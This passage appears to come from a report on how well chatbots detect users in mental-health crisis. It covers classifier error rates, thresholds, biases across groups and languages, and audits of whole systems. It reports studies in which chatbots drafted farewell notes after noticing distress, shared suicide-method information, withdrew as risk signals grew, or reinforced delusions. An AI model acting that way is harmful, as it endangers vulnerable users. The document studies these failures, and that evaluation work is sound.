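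The same errors can distort estimates of how common risky messages are. Suppose a measuring system catches 80% of risky messages and wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless ones. If the true rate were 0.05%, the system would flag 0.06% of messages, which is fairly close. If the true rate were 0.01%, it would flag 0.028%, nearly three times the true rate. The figures for psychosis and mania may therefore be the least reliable. OpenAI gave no margins of error for any of its estimates.

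Missed cases are even harder to count. At a base rate of 0.05%, researchers would have to read about 200,000 random messages to find 100 risky ones. For Ash, where risk is more common, Stamatis and colleagues used 600 random conversations to put an upper limit of 0.5% (3/600) on the share in which the whole system missed the risk. A random sample of 600 ChatGPT messages would probably contain no risky ones.

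OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests reveal weaknesses much faster than random samples, but a developer can't use their error rates in the precision formula.

### Choosing a threshold for each action

Cerebral accepted 20 false alarms to avoid one missed crisis, but the right ratio depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a message is truly risky, B the benefit of acting if it is, and H the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when:

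pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (B + H)

The table compares two actions using invented values, where one unit is the annoyance of seeing a banner for no reason. Each total is the result of taking that action for all 31,435 flags in the earlier example.

| | Crisis banner | Call to the police |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefit for each person at risk | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harm from each false alarm | 1 | 2,000 |
| Probability needed | 1% | 67% |
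| Total benefit from 450 correct flags | 45,000 | 450,000 |
| Total harm from 30,985 false alarms | 30,985 | 61,970,000 |

The benefit of calling the police is set at only ten times that of showing a banner because many people with suicidal thoughts are in no immediate danger, and a police visit could make things worse. Other values would change the totals, but at a precision of 1.4%, calling the police could be justified only if the benefit of helping one person outweighed the harm of about 69 unnecessary visits.

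If a higher threshold caught 200 of the 500 risky messages and wrongly flagged 100 harmless ones, precision would reach 67%, but 300 risky messages would not lead to a call. Precision among the messages just above the threshold would probably be lower, because the 67% average includes much clearer cases. A developer can use both thresholds, with the lower one triggering a banner for most of those 300 messages.

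Research on health services supports setting a test's required accuracy according to the action it triggers. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation of suicide-prevention programmes that used a test with a 5% false positive rate. Contacting and following up patients could be cost-effective if the test caught at least 17% of cases, but for cognitive behavioural therapy it had to catch at least 36%. Spittal and colleagues object that most people who later harmed themselves would score too low to receive either intervention.

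Before comparing a score with one of these thresholds, the developer has to correct it for the base rate. In MindGuard's training data, 38% of messages were unsafe. Suppose a classifier trained on such a mix gives a message a score of 0.85, and that this was an accurate probability for the training data. In odds, 0.85 is 5.67 to 1. If risky and harmless messages look the same in real use and only their proportions change, then:

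corrected odds = 5.67 × (0.0005 / 0.9995) / (0.38 / 0.62) ≈ 0.0046

This is a probability of about 0.5%, too low even for the banner in the table. A developer who set the threshold at 0.85 because it sounded cautious would be acting on very weak evidence.

Companies already respond differently to different risks. Anthropic's crisis banner in Claude lists helplines from ThroughLine, whose network covers more than 170 countries. In 2025, OpenAI said it directed people who expressed suicidal intent to helplines, but sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts.

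Human reviewers can handle only so many false alarms. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users sent one message a week, the classifier in the example would produce about 28 million flags. Any real first stage would have to be far more selective. Even so, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

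Parental alerts can also miss cases. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. The institute did receive four alerts in its wider testing, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

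A high threshold would explain this pattern, since an unnecessary alert could expose a teenager's private thoughts to a parent who reacts badly. A simpler explanation may be a delay that OpenAI disclosed after the tests. Its systems can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, although the institute also saw failures well after that. Parents would still expect an alert if their teenager disclosed a crisis on the first day.

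### How far the labels can be trusted

Measuring recall and precision requires knowing which messages are risky. Clinicians usually decide this, but those who reviewed ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. If half the responses were desirable, raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54.

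*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports even weaker agreement. Three experts rated language models' responses to mental-health prompts, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and more because of different clinical approaches than carelessness. Averaging their ratings could produce a standard that none of them would accept.

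Both reviews concern replies, and raters may agree more easily on how much danger a user is in. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently rated 20 posts for suicide risk on a four-level scale. Each pair of psychiatrists disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. But 20 posts is a very small sample, and the other 496 labels in the study came from a single psychiatrist.

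Labelling errors matter more when risk is rare. Suppose 500 of a million messages are truly risky. If raters wrongly marked just 0.1% of the harmless messages as risky, they would create about 1,000 false labels, twice the number of truly risky messages. A developer couldn't use those labels to confirm that a classifier's false positive rate was 0.045%. Raters would make these mistakes mostly with borderline messages, which a good classifier is also most likely to get wrong.

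### Expressed risk and future attempts

A classifier that detects suicidal thoughts in a message measures expressed risk. Predicting whether the person will attempt suicide is a separate and much harder problem.

*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years. Of those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm almost every day, 0.3% died by suicide, ten times the rate among people who reported none. Even a classifier that identified these people perfectly would be wrong about 99.7% of them if a developer treated its flags as predictions of suicide within four years.

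Algorithms designed to make such predictions do little better. In the studies of whole groups that Spittal and colleagues combined, algorithms caught 45% of suicides with a false positive rate of about 5%. The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds. It was about 10 for suicide, and the table shows the resulting precision in different populations.

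| Predicted event within a year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who gets treatment. They judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias, so the true accuracy may be even lower. A chatbot has evidence that medical records lack, including what the person is saying now, but having that evidence doesn't show that it can predict better.

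Clinicians struggle with the same task. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians had classed 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk. About 80% of the patients they classed as high-risk did not later harm themselves.

Predictions of suicide are worse over short periods, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. Using published suicide rates for people who had recently left a psychiatric hospital, Teismann and colleagues estimated about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a day. A chatbot company deciding whether to call the police needs a prediction for the next few hours.

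Any message classifier would miss some suicide attempts. Teismann and colleagues report that 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't tell anyone, and that 11 to 17% of people who have attempted suicide say they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

For reasons like these, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. Crisis detection in chatbots can still be useful, because someone who writes that they want to die may need support whether or not they would ever attempt suicide. Teismann and colleagues compare this to chest pain, which doctors take seriously without first predicting who will die. They recommend asking what led to the crisis and what the person needs, and matching care to the severity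 of what the person describes.

A chatbot can also ask those questions without making a prediction. But Teismann and colleagues acknowledge that severity alone is a poor basis for measures with serious drawbacks, such as involuntary hospital treatment, because most severely suicidal people will not die by suicide in the near future. Chatbot companies should be equally cautious about sending the police.

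## Errors that fall unevenly across languages, cultures and groups

A detector can have a good overall recall or false positive rate and still fail many people in a smaller group. In this invented example, nine in ten messages come from group A and the rest from group B, whose members might write in another dialect or language.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
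| Risky messages caught | 828 | 50 | 878 |
| Recall | 92% | 50% | 88% |
| Harmless messages | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,800 | 600 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 6% | 2.4% |

The detector misses half of group B's risky messages and is three times as likely to flag group B's harmless messages as group A's, but the overall figures barely reflect this. A developer who relies on those figures has little reason to fix the problem, since raising group A's recall by one point improves overall recall as much as raising group B's by nine.

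### Race, dialect and gender

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts of 868 people in the United States with their scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Half the participants were Black and half were White, matched by age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used "I" and "me" more often and wrote more about feeling worthless or like an outsider, but Black participants showed neither pattern.

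The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores from the posts. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the questionnaire.

| Whose posts the model learned from | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with depression scores for White participants and 0.13 for Black participants, so they explained about 15% of the variation in scores for the first group and less than 2% for the second. This made the model weak for White participants and nearly useless for Black participants, and training on Black participants' own posts didn't help.

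Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in words or tones of voice that they hadn't measured. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that Facebook posts are public, and that people who expect prejudice have good reason to save such feelings for somewhere private, perhaps including a chatbot. Rai also told Penn Today that stigma might be an explanation and that more data was needed. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, pointed out that the model trained on Black participants' posts worked better on White participants, which none of the suggested explanations accounts for.

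The methods were also dated, since they relied on word counts, topics and fixed embeddings from BERT. A current language model given a whole private conversation might do much better, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with one.

Newer models make uneven errors about emotion. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested several on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Three African American speakers of AAVE supplied the reference labels for those tweets. SpanEmo, a popular classifier based on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the AAVE tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but it made them 2.8 times as often on AAVE tweets as on the others. It also missed joy four times as often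 in AAVE tweets.

These differences did not show up in the averages. Across all emotions, GPT-4o-mini's recall was 0.70 for the whole sample and 0.69 for the AAVE tweets, and its precision was slightly higher for the AAVE tweets.

SpanEmo's 60% is partly a result of the low threshold Dorn and colleagues used, which counted an emotion as present at a score of just 0.05. The threshold can't explain GPT-4o-mini's gap, because that model gave labels instead of scores. However, the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and about a quarter of the AAVE tweets had only one labeller.

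Men's emotions are also harder for classifiers to detect. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people share their feelings and tag each post with their own mood. Every type of classifier tested, including small language models, made more errors on men's posts. Loneliness had one of the largest gaps, which matters for a chatbot that tries to identify isolated users.

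A gap in detection rates can create false differences between groups. If a classifier detects 80% of lonely posts by women and 70% of those by men, women will appear 14% lonelier (0.80 / 0.70 − 1) even when both groups are equally lonely. Smirnov and colleagues found that the false difference exceeded 10% for 48% of the combinations of model and mood. They didn't send the posts to commercial services, to protect users' privacy, so it is unclear whether the largest models have the same problem.

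### Languages other than English

The test closest to real crisis detection used calls to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained models on transcripts in Levantine Arabic and on English machine translations of the same calls. Operators had assessed the callers with the Columbia scale. A call counted as high-risk if the caller mentioned a method, some intent or a plan, and 18 of the 60 test calls met that definition.

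| Model | Language of the transcript | High-risk calls caught (of 18) | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AceGPT 70B, built for Arabic | Arabic | 12 | 0.91 |
| AceGPT 70B | English | 12 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Arabic | 10 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 16 | 0.93 |

Translation did no visible harm and seems to have helped Llama, perhaps because Llama was trained on far more English than Arabic. But a single call changes recall by almost six points, and the 95% confidence intervals for detecting 12 and 16 calls overlap widely (44 to 84% and 67 to 97%). Ma and colleagues also dropped 29 of 438 transcripts because the translation was incomplete or garbled, but a live system would still have to assess those callers.

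Training mattered more than the choice of language. Before training, AceGPT caught none of the 18 calls in Arabic, while Llama caught 11 in English. A developer who prompts a model in a new language without training it could get a detector that never raises an alarm.

A chatbot can also estimate similar risk in two languages but offer different help. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, the now-retired GPT-4o rated a friend about equally depressed when given the same description in English (68.2) and Chinese (66.7), but its likelihood of recommending a therapist was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese.

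In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested models on eight sets of posts about depression or suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had F1 scores from 0.75 to 0.87, while Ministral 8B, a small model, had scores from 0.20 to 0.56. The study included no English set for comparison.

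Raihan and colleagues also translated the posts into English and back, and report that scores fell most for Spanish and Arabic. But in their tables, with step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight sets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06. Real results would normally vary more, so the translation figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

Guardrail models have a clearer problem outside English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is based on questions written by doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. Researchers used these questions to generate safety policies and conversations, then translated both into ten African languages. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

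| Guardrail model | All in English | Conversation translated, policy in English | Both translated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |

Developers using the two gpt-oss-safeguard models would do better to keep the policy in English, even when users write in Yoruba or Zulu. Llama Guard and PolyGuard score low in English, probably because they apply fixed categories instead of a supplied policy.

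The test checked whether the chatbot's replies broke the policy, so it provides little evidence of how well the chatbot detects a user's distress. The gap between languages may also be larger than measured, because Abdullahi and colleagues excluded Tumbuka, spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia, after its translations scored close to zero for quality.

A test in a person's language can still miss problems with their dialect. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) found large gaps between varieties of Arabic, with particular problems for the Maghrebi dialects of North Africa. Stronger models narrow some gaps between languages. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which scored replies to children, two small Llama models did much worse in Urdu and also worse in Hindi, while stronger models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 held up better in Hindi.

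### Teenagers' slang and children's hints

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested 100 slang expressions on 24 people aged 11 to 14, on parents and professional moderators, and on four language models. The young people recognised 92% of the possible harms, compared with 35 to 38% for the adults and 32 to 42% for the models.

This comparison favours the young people, because the models' answers were judged against the young people's own interpretations. The young people also saw screenshots of the expressions in use, while the models received each expression alone. Most of the harms involved harassment, not suicide risk, and both the slang and the models are now old. But the difficulty remains, because many of the expressions can be friendly or cruel depending on the conversation.

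Some young people use coded language on purpose. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in at least 11% of 1,755 harmful videos recommended to teenagers on two Chinese platforms. Many were everyday phrases, so a longer keyword list would also flag innocent uses. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) reported that giving language models information about what young people find hurtful also made them flag too many harmless remarks.

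Younger children may disclose abuse without slang, mentioning it in passing while asking for something else. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 17 sets of safety categories and found none for a child reporting that someone else is hurting them. They also sent five invented messages to six chatbots. All six recognised the harm when a child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. But none of the 30 replies to the five messages asked an open question such as "What happened?", which specialists in interviewing children recommend after a partial disclosure.

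### Autistic users and second-language writers

No published tests appear to measure how accurately chatbots estimate emotion or suicide risk for autistic people or for people writing in a second language. The closest evidence concerns tools that try to detect AI-written text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen such tools, which flagged English learners' essays more often than other essays. *Style as a Confound* (2026) links such errors to simpler sentences, repetition and a narrower vocabulary. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector also flagged posts by people who were probably autistic more often. These findings show that a classifier can misclassify people because of their ordinary writing style, but they don't show that emotion or risk detectors do.

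In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), several language models labelled "autie" and "aspie" as ableist even when autistic people were using the words to describe themselves. Haroon (2024) notes in *TwIPS* that many autistic people already put considerable effort into changing how they write so that others won't misunderstand them. A chatbot that misjudged their tone would add to that effort.

*Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025) found that feedback by non-native English speakers scored as more positive than feedback by native speakers (0.465 against 0.413, among 474 students). The non-native speakers may have been more positive, or they may have used a few polite stock phrases that raised their scores. If stock phrases raised the scores, a chatbot could miss distress in these speakers' writing.

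### Where the gaps come from

Most safety data is first written in English. *CREST* (2025), a guardrail model for 100 languages, was trained on data translated into 13 of them and relies on similarities between languages to cover the rest. Models can also learn false clues from their training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score, so a harmless message in Hindi or Arabic could trigger a safety response.

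Labels are another cause of uneven errors. The raters for GoEmotions were all from India, though the comments came from an American website. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, the better models mostly agreed more with people who didn't speak AAVE than with those who did. Swearing also influenced the models and the non-speakers more than it influenced the AAVE speakers, who presumably knew when it was friendly. Smirnov and colleagues examined a separate set of descriptions with the emotion word removed, and found that readers chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of men's descriptions and 23.6% of women's. The labels may pass on readers' mistakes, or men's writing may contain fewer clues, but we can't tell which from this result.

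Translation into English can remove signs of distress from a message or add false ones. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe may describe distress as *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much", which sounds mild in English. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* reports that "I" was not an important sign of depression, partly because Chinese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence. An English translation would usually have to supply the "I", which a classifier trained on English might then count as evidence of depression.

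### Possible remedies

Local annotators are the most obvious remedy for bad labels, and local data can help too. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, a small Arabic model trained on the dialects beat the prompted language models, though the researchers didn't test the largest ones. But Rai and colleagues trained on Black participants' posts and got no improvement for that group. Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on community histories and folk tales, and its false-anger ratio was still 2.6.

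Separate thresholds can help when a model ranks messages well but its usual threshold suits one group better than another. In the Lebanese test, the best Arabic and English models had similar AUROCs, but the Arabic model caught 12 high-risk calls with 3 false alarms, while the English model caught 16 with 6. A lower threshold for Arabic would probably have narrowed the gap. Separate thresholds wouldn't have helped much in the study by Rai and colleagues, because the model could barely rank Black participants.

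No choice of thresholds makes every error rate equal across groups. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate for two groups. If 1% of messages from the first group and 0.1% from the second are risky, precision will be 45% for the first and 7% for the second. The developer has to decide which inequality does less harm, given the action the detector triggers.

Using a different threshold for each language is fairly practical because software can usually identify the language of a message. A chatbot would have to ask about or guess a user's race or neurotype to set thresholds by those traits, and it would apply the wrong threshold if it guessed wrong.

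Reporting results by group is easier to defend, and *SalamahBench* (2026) supports it with evidence that overall scores for Arabic models can miss weaknesses in particular dialects and types of harm. But it is difficult to find enough cases. To measure a recall of 80% to within about five points, a developer needs roughly 250 truly risky messages from each group. At ChatGPT's estimated base rate, finding that many would take about 500,000 random messages per group.

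The developer also has to know who belongs to each group, which can mean collecting data on race, disability or gender alongside evidence of suicidal thoughts. A company that doesn't collect this data protects its users' privacy but can't tell whether its detector makes more errors for some groups. Volunteers can supply the information, as they did for Rai and colleagues, but they may differ from people who don't volunteer. Dorn and colleagues used a less intrusive method, scoring the dialect of each tweet instead of identifying the writer's race. A developer could also have native speakers write the same message in several dialects and compare the scores, without collecting any user's personal details.

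A chatbot can avoid many of these errors by asking users of any background what they meant, for example when a message could be either anger or banter. But if it asks only when its detector flags a message, it will more often question people from groups that the detector tends to flag wrongly, and it will never ask the people the detector misses. It therefore needs a low threshold for asking, or needs to ask as an ordinary part of any conversation about personal troubles.

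## What audits and simulated users show about whole systems

A detector's error rates describe only one part of a chatbot. The model may still respond well when the detector misses something, or it may fail to act on a correct flag. Researchers therefore also test complete systems, either by examining real conversations or by having a language model play the user.

These tests often merge the questions of whether the system noticed the risk, whether it acted on it, and whether the action suited the person. For example, a user who has talked about being a burden may ask for help finishing a letter. If the chatbot drafts the letter without comment, it may have missed the danger, or it may have noticed and carried on. If it gives a helpline number and then drafts a farewell letter, it has noticed the risk and acted on it, but drafting the letter is harmful. A test that checks only for the helpline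 number would count this second reply as a success.

### Noticing without acting

VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source test from the mental-health company Spring Health. One language model plays a user, who in most cases is at some risk of suicide, and another judges the chatbot's replies on five separate dimensions. The judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. It stops assessing a dimension at the first failure it finds, so the developer can see what caused a low rating.

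In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues sought to validate an earlier version by having clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation, giving 270 ratings per dimension. The table shows the main reasons they gave for the worst rating, "high potential for harm".

| What the chatbot did wrong | Share of ratings |
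|---|---:|
| Failed to flag the risk | 1.5% |
| Failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe | 53.3% |
| Gave no specific, valid crisis service open at all hours | 15.2% |
| Ignored the user's barriers to getting help | 11.5% |
| Failed to suggest both professional help and a trusted person | 10.4% |
| Diagnosed the user with a mental-health condition | 10.0% |
| Shared information about possible suicide methods | 3.7% |

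The chatbots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but more than half the time they didn't ask the obvious follow-up question. Without asking, a chatbot can't distinguish a passing wish to be dead from a plan for suicide that night, and has little basis for choosing between a gentle suggestion and an urgent one. The percentages include conversations where the clinicians saw no risk, so the failures were somewhat more common where there was risk. OpenAI has since replaced both of its models in this test.

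Newer research has similar findings. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME, reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. The research appears to be DistressBench, a test by the company Scale AI. According to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but made no referral in about 35% of test conversations. That figure is a share of conversations, not of chatbots as the headline states. The problem was worst in longer conversations, where the models offered empathy instead of practical help.

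A missing referral is more serious for some users than for others. Someone with suicidal thoughts should be told about a crisis line, but someone who is miserable about an exam may not need one. A chatbot that recommended a crisis line to both would get a perfect score if the audit counted only referrals.

A 2025 study tested chatbots with simulated teenagers and scored referral separately from empathy. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini failed to suggest appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Companion chatbots did worse on all five of the study's measures, including empathy. The 25% and the 35% come from different models and different simulated users, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots have become worse.

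Chatbots also have more trouble noticing distress when people only hint at it. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle cues when the company Mpathic tested them in 300 role plays designed by clinicians. In the VERA-MH conversations, clinicians judged that about 73% of the simulated users at risk were moderately or highly open about it, which may partly explain why the chatbots so rarely failed to flag the risk.

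A crisis banner can fail even when the reply is good, because a separate classifier usually triggers it. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review on the website of the app Veisund, Moen (2026) describes a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its banner for 4 of 14 vignettes (short invented cases) about suicidal thoughts. That is 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 58%. Even 58% would be poor, since showing the banner unnecessarily does so little harm. The count covers only the banner, not what the chatbot wrote in its replies.

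VERA-MH has the opposite limitation because it grades only the text of the reply and ignores banners and alerts to human staff. A chatbot that asks good questions but rarely shows its banner could do well on VERA-MH and badly on the vignettes. Moen also cites a test in which none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full standard for crisis response. An all-or-nothing standard is useful for deciding whether to recommend a product, but a chatbot that narrowly misses it gets the same result as one that notices nothing.

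### Help and harm in the same reply

In August 2026 the San Francisco nonprofit Transluce published a much larger test. It simulated over 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce measured 14 kinds of behaviour.

Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. But most still helped too readily with farewell notes, fiction about suicide and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task."

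Poor detection is probably only part of the explanation. Transluce also found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply, as when a model urged the user to seek support and then supplied the farewell note. Such a model has evidently noticed something, but it still completes the request. Aquilina and colleagues similarly found that weaker models recognised distress in delusional conversations but did little about it.

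Axios calls the mixed replies an improvement on older systems, which were more likely to produce the harmful material with no safety message. That seems right, but the improvement is smaller than a count of hotline messages would suggest. A chatbot could instead decline to write the note and ask who it is for. Refusing all dark fiction would fail the novelist from the earlier examples and might teach a distressed writer to say less.

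A chatbot can also respond to risk by withdrawing. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, whereas clinical best practice is to do the opposite. The researchers warn that withdrawing could discourage people from seeking help or make them feel abandoned. They suggest that other models may behave similarly, but they have evidence from only one. A test that checks only for referrals would miss this problem if the chatbot gave a hotline number before closing the subject.

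Chatbots can also reassure too much. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes 810 simulated conversations in which validation and other seemingly supportive replies could strengthen the user's symptoms. Concerning chatbot behaviour was most common with simulated psychosis and mania and least common with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It often built up over several replies.

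### The audit of Ash

The audit of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, covered 20,000 conversations with real users instead of simulated ones. It looked for suicidal thoughts and self-injury that Ash's separate classifier had missed. The classifier first runs a high-recall detector, and a language model then verifies what the detector flags.

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An LLM judge assessed each conversation four times. September conversations were flagged if the judge found risk at least once, and December conversations if it found risk at least three times. Two clinical psychologists then read the flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had missed, and a third settled their disagreements.

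| | September | December | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The LLM judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Ash's classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| The conversational model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The three conversations without crisis resources all involved self-injury, not suicidal thoughts:

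- One user wrote "SH" in the last message, which the clinicians thought could mean self-harm. Ash may simply not have noticed.
- Ash persuaded another user to commit to contacting someone but gave no hotline number.
- Ash helped a third user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources. The user later wrote that the urge had gone away after the conversation.

The third reply failed the audit's test, but it may have suited the user better than a standard hotline message, since the user had received crisis resources a week earlier. One grateful comment can't show that this approach is generally safe, but it shows why counting hotline messages is a poor measure of good care.

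How serious three failures seem depends on the denominator. They make up 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged, and 3.8% of the 80 risky ones that the classifier missed. The last figure best measures how well the conversational model handles risky conversations that the classifier misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%.

The audit also shows that, among the conversations the judge flagged, the classifier caught at most 85% of those with real risk. Clinicians didn't review the 456 conversations that both systems had flagged. If all of them contained real risk, the classifier caught 456 of 536 risky conversations, or 85%. If only half did, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%. Ash's strong overall result therefore depended heavily on the conversational model detecting risk that the classifier had missed.

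The absence of failures in December doesn't show that Ash had improved. The judge raised fewer than half as many flags under its stricter rule, which could have excluded a case like a single ambiguous "SH".

The main audit also did not measure the classifier's false positives, because clinicians read only conversations that the classifier had not flagged. If the classifier had flagged every conversation, the audit would have found no errors. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, acknowledge that later studies need to measure false positives.

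Their later sample of 600 random conversations was a fairer test of the LLM judge, because clinicians read every one. The judge found all 6 risky conversations, and the conversational model had given crisis resources in each.

The 594 harmless conversations are enough to estimate the judge's false positive rate reasonably well, but the six risky ones show very little about its recall. A judge that missed one risky conversation in ten would still find all six 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and one that missed three in ten would do so 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that recall was at least 95%, the researchers would need 59 risky conversations with no misses. At Ash's rate of one in 100, clinicians would have to read about 5,900 conversations to find that many.

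The same problem affects the upper limit of 0.5% on failures by the whole system. Only 1% of the sample contained risk, so Ash could fail in half of the risky conversations and still be within that limit.

Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash and several GPT models on existing sets of single messages, and the results varied widely between sets. GPT-5.1 responded safely all 2,000 times to one set about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. On self-harm and suicide prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, 44% of GPT-5.1's responses were harmful, compared with 0.4% of Ash's. The first set is now too easy to show differences between current systems, so a developer who reported only that score would make GPT-5.1 look almost flawless.

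### How far to trust simulated users and LLM judges

An audit like Ash's can find failures only after real people have experienced them. Simulated users let a developer test a model before release, including for dangers that are rare in ordinary use. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated users are and how well the judge identifies bad replies.

The validation of VERA-MH gives encouraging evidence for using an LLM as the judge. Agreement among clinicians had an alpha of 0.77, and agreement between the four LLM judges tested and the clinicians' consensus had alphas of 0.77 to 0.82. Each judge was very consistent when it rated the same conversations five times. Other studies of mental-health replies have found much weaker agreement between experts, so VERA-MH's narrow questions probably help raters agree.

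The clinicians had also trained together on the rubric and received feedback during the study. They and the researchers all worked for Spring Health. Their agreement shows that people can apply the company's standard consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might prefer a different standard. When these clinicians disagreed, 27.5% of the disagreements were between the best rating and the worst.

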